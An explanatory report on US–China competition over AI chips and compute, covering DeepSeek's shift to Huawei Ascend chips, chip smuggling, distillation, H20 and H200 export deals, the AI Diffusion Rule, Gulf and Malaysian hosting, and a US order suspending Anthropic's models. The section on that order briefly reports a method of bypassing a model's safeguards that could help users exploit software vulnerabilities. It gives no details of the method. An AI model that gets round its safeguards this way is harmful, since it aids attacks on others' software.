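DeepSeek tried to move its training to Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese news site 36Kr, in a translation by ChinaTalk, reports that the move was one reason V4 arrived late and that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025. Training is harder on a new chip than serving (running a finished model for users) because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks, and a single fault can stop them all. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) also finds that Chinese chipmakers have had success with serving but struggle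 with training.

In June 2026 a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens, and it took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million training GPU-hours. A harder test should come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend 950s (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that his company was already training its next model on its own chips. Alibaba has not published the scale or the results, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

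Huawei's chips have done better at serving models. On 1 December DeepSeek published two hours of data from its live service for V4.1 Flash, a later model. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds on the Ascend 950DT and 205 on an unnamed competitor, a difference few users would notice. UDN's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%* identifies the competitor as a Blackwell and puts revenue per chip at $17.60 an hour for the Ascend and $47.50 for the Blackwell.

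DeepSeek therefore needs about 2.7 Ascends to earn as much as it would with one Blackwell. The company chose which two hours of data to publish and gave no prices for chips or electricity, so the data do not establish which chip is cheaper to use. Deutsche Bank estimates that DeepSeek could earn a gross margin of about 80% on the Ascend, but treats this as an upper limit. The bank also says large-scale training still requires foreign chips.

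### How much compute each country has

No public count covers all the AI chips in the United States or China. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power in their list of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. They estimated that the list covered only 10–20% of the world's total. They also counted machines by location, so a cluster that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

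Figures for new chips suggest a larger gap. ChinaTalk equates the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Huawei planned to ship in 2026 with one week of American chip production, adjusted for quality. Epoch AI's estimates lead to a similar result. At about half an H100 each, the 950PRs equal roughly 375,000 H100s, while Nvidia's expected output for the year averages the equivalent of 440,000 H100s a week.

But Huawei's output alone understates China's supply. Chinese data centres still received more accelerators from Nvidia than from Huawei in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. And not all of Nvidia's other chips go to American developers. The leading American companies still plan on a scale that few Chinese companies can match. OpenAI's agreements with four suppliers total about 28 gigawatts, while Wu told investors in November that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts.

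DeepSeek has had to ration its service. When it released V4, it warned that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and said the price should fall once Huawei shipped more Ascend 950s. OhmyNews reports that users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, ran 59 trillion tokens through V4.1 Flash in one week of November, four times as many as two months earlier. On 16 November DeepSeek capped daily use and conversation length for free users. It has raised about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) this year, and reportedly plans to spend the largest part on its own data centres.

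### Old stock, rented clusters and smuggling

Chinese companies bought many of their best chips before the United States restricted their export. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, and the H800s that trained V3 were legal when Nvidia sold them. These chips still work, but they lose value as American developers move to faster ones.

Renting abroad gave the large Chinese internet companies access to newer ones. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) in 2027 on Nvidia chips and computing services, and that Alibaba had planned to spend even more overseas. At $2 an hour, $4.2 billion would rent about 240,000 GPUs for a year, more than a hundred times the number that trained V3. (Newer chips cost more, and part of the money was for purchases.)

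Since the remote-access rule of November 2026, Tencent has considered moving up to half of this budget to Chinese suppliers, while Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting money to domestic chips. All three are waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule before settling on an amount. They may struggle to spend the money in China because SMIC can expand only slowly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

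Smuggling also brings in some chips. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with using a company that claimed to deal in real estate to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and other countries. The case included 400 A100s that reached China. A month later prosecutors in Texas announced guilty pleas in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that the defendants had exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

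Prosecutors can count only the chips they find, so their cases give a minimum for the number smuggled. A few thousand smuggled chips would barely change China's total, but they could train a model like V4-Pro if one developer had them all. The United States can therefore limit how many Chinese companies get near the frontier more easily than it can keep all of them away.

### Training on the answers of American models

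A developer can save compute by using a stronger model to train its own, a method called distillation. The developer can train its model on the stronger model's answers or, as Deccan Herald explains, have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers. Both approaches reduce the trial and error needed to learn what a good answer looks like.

Developers commonly use one of their own models to help train another. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. For V4, it first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

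The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. The American official who spoke about the Blackwells also said DeepSeek had probably distilled models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Says DeepSeek Trained New AI on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The day before V4's release, the White House accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale. DeepSeek has said it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. It could still have used some by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT.

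Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much distillation contributed to V4. The method is better for catching up than for taking the lead, because someone else must first train the stronger model. American companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, though they cannot easily tell a customer with many questions from a competitor collecting answers.

### How far behind the models are

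Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair guide to how far China lags, although some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro model is three to six months behind on reasoning tests. According to ChinaTalk, the real gap feels larger.

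These estimates agree fairly well, but a lag on benchmarks can understate the gap in research and deployment. Outsiders can test only the models they can access, and American companies often use a better model internally before releasing it. Distillation can also raise scores on familiar kinds of questions more than it improves performance on long or unusual tasks. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, reports that V4.1 Flash needs much less memory but still invents facts when it works as an agent, and that frontier models remain far more capable.

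Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model its developer can run. If two developers have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can serve ten times as many customers or run ten times as many agents on software and research. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was an excellent model, but the company could not serve everyone who wanted to use it.

The difference in how many experiments developers can run may matter even more. If testing a new idea takes 1,000 chips for ten days, a developer with 50,000 research chips can run about 1,800 tests a year, while one with 5,000 can run about 180. The smaller developer may choose its tests better or read about the larger one's results, but it will miss ideas that only a wide search would find. Much of this disadvantage would appear in later models rather than in today's scores.

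The lag can also overstate the practical gap. In the third week of November, DeepSeek handled more than half of the tokens processed by the ten most popular models on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users tend to care about price, so they are not typical of all customers, but many of them evidently find a cheap model good enough.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Chinese researchers turned towards saving compute after the first broad controls of October 2022. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that China placed relatively more emphasis on compression, efficient serving and adapting models with less compute. They do not claim that the controls caused this shift. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls and drew many researchers to language models. Chinese developers had much less money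 than American ones, so they would have had to economise anyway.

The evidence from DeepSeek is mixed. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The H800's slow connections gave his engineers an obvious reason to overlap communication with calculation. But mixture of experts saved far more, and it goes back to work published in 2017, long before the controls, by researchers at Google, which had plenty of chips. Nvidia had built fast 8-bit arithmetic into the H800. It also gave DeepSeek technical support with the chip, according to a Republican congressman's letter described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

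The shortage of computing power probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, but it also slowed the company down. The attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips seems to have delayed V4 by months, and 36Kr reports that DeepSeek postponed work on image generation because it lacked compute and cash. American developers also have reason to be efficient, since their training runs are larger and a method that halves the cost of a run saves them more money than it saves DeepSeek.

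Even where scarcity has led to better methods, they give Chinese developers little lasting advantage, because DeepSeek publishes them. Meta, for example, adopted mixture of experts for Llama 4 in April 2025. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a developer with 10,000 chips can do the work of 20,000 and a developer with 100,000 can do the work of 200,000, so the ratio between them is still ten to one. American companies publish fewer of their own methods, so they may gain more from this exchange than they give. But methods that DeepSeek tailors to Ascend chips or slow connections are worth less to a developer with Nvidia's fastest systems.

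*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that controls on compute give false reassurance, partly because Chinese companies have trained excellent models on chips that complied with the rules. The argument is strong if the controls are meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of China, because better methods steadily reduce the number of chips that capability requires. It is weaker if they are meant to preserve an American lead, because the same methods help American developers too. Greater efficiency would shrink the lead only if extra compute brought diminishing gains, or if Chinese developers could keep their best methods secret.

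## The sale of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

Since 2025 the US government has twice allowed Nvidia to sell China a previously blocked chip in return for a share of the revenue. The first was the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, and the second was the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's computing power. American companies applied to export more than three million AI chips to China under the H200 policy, but few reached Chinese data centres, mainly because Beijing held them back.

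### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration told the company it needed one. Nvidia expected cancelled orders to cost it $5.5 billion, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter'*. In July the government promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their Chinese revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

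The agreement was legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute bars BIS from charging for considering a licence application. At the end of August, Nvidia said that the government had issued some licences but had not published a rule to put the 15% payment into effect.

By then Beijing had turned against the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

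### How rare earths entered the bargain

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May.

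In June, American and Chinese negotiators agreed in London that China would speed up its rare-earth licences and the United States would lift several recent export restrictions. When the United States reversed its H20 ban in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the agreement on magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the ban a negotiating chip.

In October, China went further and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States controls chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American tools. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. Less than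 six weeks later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

American officials linked the H20 sales to rare earths, but the link for the H200 is an inference from the timing. Trump's stated reason for the H200 sales was that they would cut demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), and two senior Democrats asked the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement with Beijing. China may also have wanted another concession more than the H200. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators were asking for looser controls on HBM. More HBM would let Huawei finish more Ascend chips, while Nvidia's chips compete with them.

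### The terms for the H200

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, with a 25% share for the government. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
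- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers must have procedures to screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The US government collects its 25% as an import duty. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that chips made abroad must enter the United States and incur the duty before they can go to China. H200s made in Taiwan therefore pass through the United States on their way to China. An import duty is presumably also easier to defend in court than a tax on exports.

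Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed licence conditions, and that Nvidia collected edits from two of the buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, and passed on their position to American officials. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The department says it has long discussed licence conditions with applicants.

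### Applications, approvals and deliveries

From December 2025 to May 2026, American companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. These figures, the fullest available, come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, a disclosure of 19 November 2026. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, BIS approved all the chips requested for Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, but only 75,000 of roughly 950,000 for Alibaba.

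On 24 February an American enforcement official said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Almost all of the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted as delivered to Chinese data centres in the first half of the year must therefore have been other models, or chips that came without a licence.

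Deliveries picked up in the autumn. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters' findings that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At the price of about $27,000 reported by Forkast, that revenue would equal about 89,000 H200s. The actual number may be lower, because the revenue covers all licensed Hopper-generation products.

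| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approvals, Nvidia and AMD | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| H200s sold to China, estimated from revenue | About 89,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

Critics of the policy have sometimes confused approved sales with shipments. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it astonishing that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That percentage is based on approvals, and according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), the committee's records mark many of the largest approved orders,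 including those for Alibaba and Tencent, as "not shipped". Business Today reports that of the four companies included in the percentage, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved its orders. Better support for McGuire's concern about military users comes from a Khaleej Times report that a blacklisted Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October.

On 17 November 2026, just after BIS released its remote-access rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American authorities are investigating for possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang returned after 11 days at Trump's urging and defended sales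 to China before the Senate on 3 December, but the halt still appeared to be in force the next day.

### What 879,000 chips would add

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, but more and faster memory. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, their combined 16-bit peak would be about 8.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That nearly equals Epoch AI's estimate for all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026, so the approved chips could have given China as much computing power as its main domestic maker supplies in a year. Nvidia produces that much computing power worldwide in about two weeks. On the assumptions used earlier, a single cluster of that size could repeat Grok 4's training in 17 days.

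This total is an upper bound because it counts every approved chip as delivered. The 89,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold in the autumn quarter equal about a tenth of Huawei's annual output. The total also depends on the mix of chips, but this uncertainty is smaller. The records do not list models, but according to Hindustan Times' account of them, at least 225,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. If those were MI325Xs, which are about a third faster than the H200 on paper, the total would be 8% higher.

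Beijing could quickly close much of the gap between approvals and deliveries. The H200s in Hong Kong equal roughly two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, and if they are still there, they need only Chinese permission to cross the border.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang argues that access to Nvidia's chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while a ban forces them to build their own. Any such dependence would come mainly from software. Developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to Huawei's Ascend chips is slow and risky, as DeepSeek found.

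Chinese companies still want the chips. Forkast cites a Reuters report that they ordered more than two million H200s after the January decision, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock.

But the Chinese government has limited those orders to reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said in August that Beijing had restricted the sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that China's leaders "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He concluded that selling them chips gives them a boost during the years this will take, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China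 will help the US* (2026). Amodei has a commercial interest in the issue because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Huang has one too.

The sales are also unlikely to take much business from Huawei until it can make enough chips to meet demand. If Huawei already sells every Ascend it can make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without displacing a Huawei chip.

China's dependence on Nvidia's chips is useful to the United States only if Washington can threaten to cut off supply, and each threat gives Chinese buyers a reason to find other suppliers. The United States blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. A sensible Chinese company would respond by buying Nvidia's chips while it can and preparing for another cutoff.

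### Whether sales pay for American research

Nvidia's supporters also argue that Chinese revenue helps pay for the next generation of American chips. Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion a year in 2025, but Nvidia's actual sales there were much smaller. The $2.4 billion in the autumn quarter was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today, and that was before the 25% duty.

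Lost Chinese sales also cost Nvidia little during a shortage, because it can sell to other customers. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule could remove $44–62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2027. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog for chips such as Vera Rubin. If she is right, Chinese sales add little to Nvidia's research budget, though they would add much more if demand elsewhere fell.

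### Whether sales shrink the American lead

Opponents argue that China gains most from the chips it cannot make. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo says China will be unable to produce a chip as powerful as the H200 until 2028. Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected to the H200 decision because it rested partly on Huawei's claimed progress. He said Huawei had made those gains with parts it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. TechInsights' teardowns of Huawei's Ascend 910C support his account of where the parts came from.

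The deliveries so far have probably affected the gap between the United States and China modestly and individual companies more. A developer with 10,000 H200s could repeat the main training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about four weeks, but would need four years to repeat Grok 4's. Full delivery of the approved chips would have narrowed the gap more, especially in serving models, where the H200's fast memory helps most. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so 879,000 of them would supply 5.3 million stacks. That is two-fifths as many as China stockpiled before the United States restricted HBM sales, and the H200's stacks are of a newer type.

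Moolenaar has proposed a compromise that would let American companies sell chips slightly better than the best ones China mass-produces. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes this as a standard that would rise as Chinese chips improve. The rule would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without selling China a much better chip. But China is short of chips of every quality, so the rule would also need to limit how many chips are sold to protect the American lead.

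The amount of wafers and memory needed for these sales depends on whether Nvidia takes the chips from stock or makes new ones. At the 27 good dies per wafer assumed earlier, 879,000 new H200s would need about 33,000 wafers from TSMC's 5 nm generation. The same wafers could instead make about 440,000 Nvidia B200s, with slightly more total computing power than the H200s. TSMC's lines for that generation were already full, so making new H200s for China would very probably have displaced other chips, regardless of what exporters certified to BIS.

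Selling chips already in stock requires no new wafers, but American cloud companies might have bought those chips during the shortage. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong also used scarce wafers and memory, and neither American nor Chinese developers can use them while they are in storage.

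## How other countries obtain chips, computing power and models

A country that neither designs nor makes leading AI chips can get access to frontier AI in four ways. It can buy chips and run them itself, let an American company build a data centre there, rent computing power abroad, or use a model that someone else has trained. Buying chips costs the most but gives the most control, because a foreign government cannot easily take them back once they are in place. If an American company owns the data centre, that company decides who uses the chips, even though they are in another country. A supplier can withdraw a rented cluster or an online model at any time, and its government can force it to. Open-weight models are an exception, since a country that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own chips.

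### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to regulate advanced chip exports worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups the country was in. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, count 18 close allies in the group with preferential access. Embargoed countries such as China could have imported almost no advanced chips, and all other countries could have imported them up to a limit.

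The basic limit for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, a developer with all 50,000 in one cluster would need about 290 days to repeat xAI's Grok 4 training run. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and a government could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States. A company that met strict security standards could apply for its own allowance of up to about 320,000 H100s. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. Middle-group countries could therefore use AI widely, while most frontier training would stay in the United States and its closest allies.

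The rule also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 used about five times that many. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about a tenth of the threshold, and BIS exempted open-weight models in any case. Foreign customers could still use a controlled model over the internet, because its weights stayed on the developer's servers.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, lists the burden on industry and the anger of partners with "second-tier" status among the agency's reasons. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were in the middle group. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* notes that several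 prominent American companies criticised the rule while other AI companies supported it.

Opponents also warned that the limits would drive middle-group countries to Huawei. This objection was weak for chips, because Huawei could not meet demand in China. BIS also tried to discourage foreign buyers by warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The objection was stronger for models, since Chinese developers can supply open-weight models to every country without shipping hardware.

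The Trump administration has not replaced the rule with another general scheme. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. Under the draft, the department would have quickly approved orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s. For clusters of 200,000 or more, it would have required security assurances from the foreign government and investment in American AI infrastructure from the operator.

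In November 2026 BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights. Exporters still need licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), plus Malaysia and four others added by that month's rule. BIS now presumes it will approve applications for many of these countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The largest orders depend on bilateral bargaining, which favours countries with money, electricity or military value to Washington.

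### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has chips, computing power and models. Its main AI company is G42 of Abu Dhabi, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 used to work with Huawei, which made American officials worry that Chinese companies might obtain restricted technology through the Gulf. Since October 2023, exporters have needed American licences to send advanced chips to the UAE.

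G42 sided with the United States, promising to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its Chinese investments. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* quotes a White House adviser who called G42's use of Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development".

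In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI and announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. At the rate Nvidia's chief executive gave for OpenAI's data centres, 5 gigawatts would power 2 to 2.5 million GPUs. G42 is to build the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle, with an initial 200 megawatts planned for 2026. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

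Approvals have been much smaller. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought chips equal to 21,500 A100s into the UAE, or about 6,800 H100s, and had licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. Later that month the Commerce Department approved the first large sale to G42 itself, up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. Those chips would use less than a tenth of the campus's first gigawatt. Their computing power is still more than twice what the Diffusion Rule's basic limit would have allowed the whole country over three years, though G42 might have qualified for the larger company allowance. The government does not routinely publish deliveries, so it is uncertain how many of these chips are now running in Abu Dhabi.

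As a condition of approval, the department requires G42 to meet strict security and reporting rules, whose details it has not published. Tom's Hardware reports that the Gulf states also had to spend a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home, which would roughly double the cost of each project.

BIS eased the terms in July 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. So can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption does not cover Emirati state-owned companies. To justify the exemption, BIS cites the UAE's close military ties with the United States, its investments there, which BIS values at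 over $1 trillion, and its controls on sensitive technology.

G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, have the same exemption only until 6 April 2027. BIS expects them to "become U.S. companies" by then, though the rule does not define what that involves. If they haven't, they must apply to keep the exemption. Any other private Emirati company has to ask BIS for approval, and National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* warns that this process is still undefined. Approved companies must still follow BIS's rules on forbidden uses and users, so they cannot freely rent large clusters to Chinese customers.

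### Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

Saudi Arabia has followed a similar course. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, received approval for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day and has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. But the country has no exemption like the UAE's, so exporters still need a licence for each Saudi buyer, though BIS's default is to approve them.

Malaysia became a host without any such agreement. Land and electricity in Johor, next to Singapore, attracted both American cloud companies and operators that rented chips to Chinese companies. Until November 2026, exporters could ship to most of them without a licence. A lot of investment arrived quickly, but the Malaysian government had no American commitment to rely on when BIS changed the rules. The new licence requirement falls mainly on Malaysian and other foreign operators, because American companies are largely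 exempt.

The Malaysian government has tried to show that it can police the chip trade itself. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures might help Malaysia get easier terms later, as the UAE's export controls did for the UAE.

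### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government also cut off foreign access to models. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5, a version of it with extra safeguards for general release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

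The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The US government was worried that a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards might let users find and exploit software vulnerabilities. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says that a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had discovered the method. Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. If it was serious, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit the danger, because an American criminal could have exploited it as easily as a foreign one.

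On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of trusted American organisations and to its own foreign employees. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Anthropic agreed in return to work with the government on standards for future models. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company introduced new filters for cyber requests and promised the government access to models before release.

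Allies got no exemption at first. Their companies and government agencies lost the models without warning, and usually had no claim under their contracts. France's president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The immediate damage was probably limited, since customers could switch to older models or other developers. But OpenAI then restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, so having a second American supplier offered little protection.

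Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers saw this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Until then, foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. BIS faced a similar objection to its rule on remote access to chips. In November it repealed the general control on model weights but kept the power, used in June, to impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. Foreign governments therefore have no published threshold for judging which models they could lose access to.

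### Hosts or independent developers

In principle, the Gulf states could soon have enough chips to train a frontier model. If G42 put 35,000 GB300s in one cluster, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five and a half months. That calculation excludes earlier experiments and the chips needed to serve users afterwards, and its benchmark is a model from July 2025. G42 would also need researchers with experience of such runs, who mostly work for American and Chinese companies.

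The UAE has trained its own language models since 2023, but none has led the field. One of the best known is K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in 2025. It is based on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The country's role as a host and investor is more valuable. Its state-backed fund MGX owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund.

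Hosting data centers gives a country some influence, since American companies that are short of electricity will not want to lose a gigawatt of capacity. But these companies can move much of their work to other sites, while the host cannot easily find another supplier of chips. If G42 becomes an American company, the UAE will have even less independence as a developer, whatever it gains as a host.

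Woodward and Rogoyski argue that only a few countries can afford full independence in AI. The cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours, and run models on chips under their own control.

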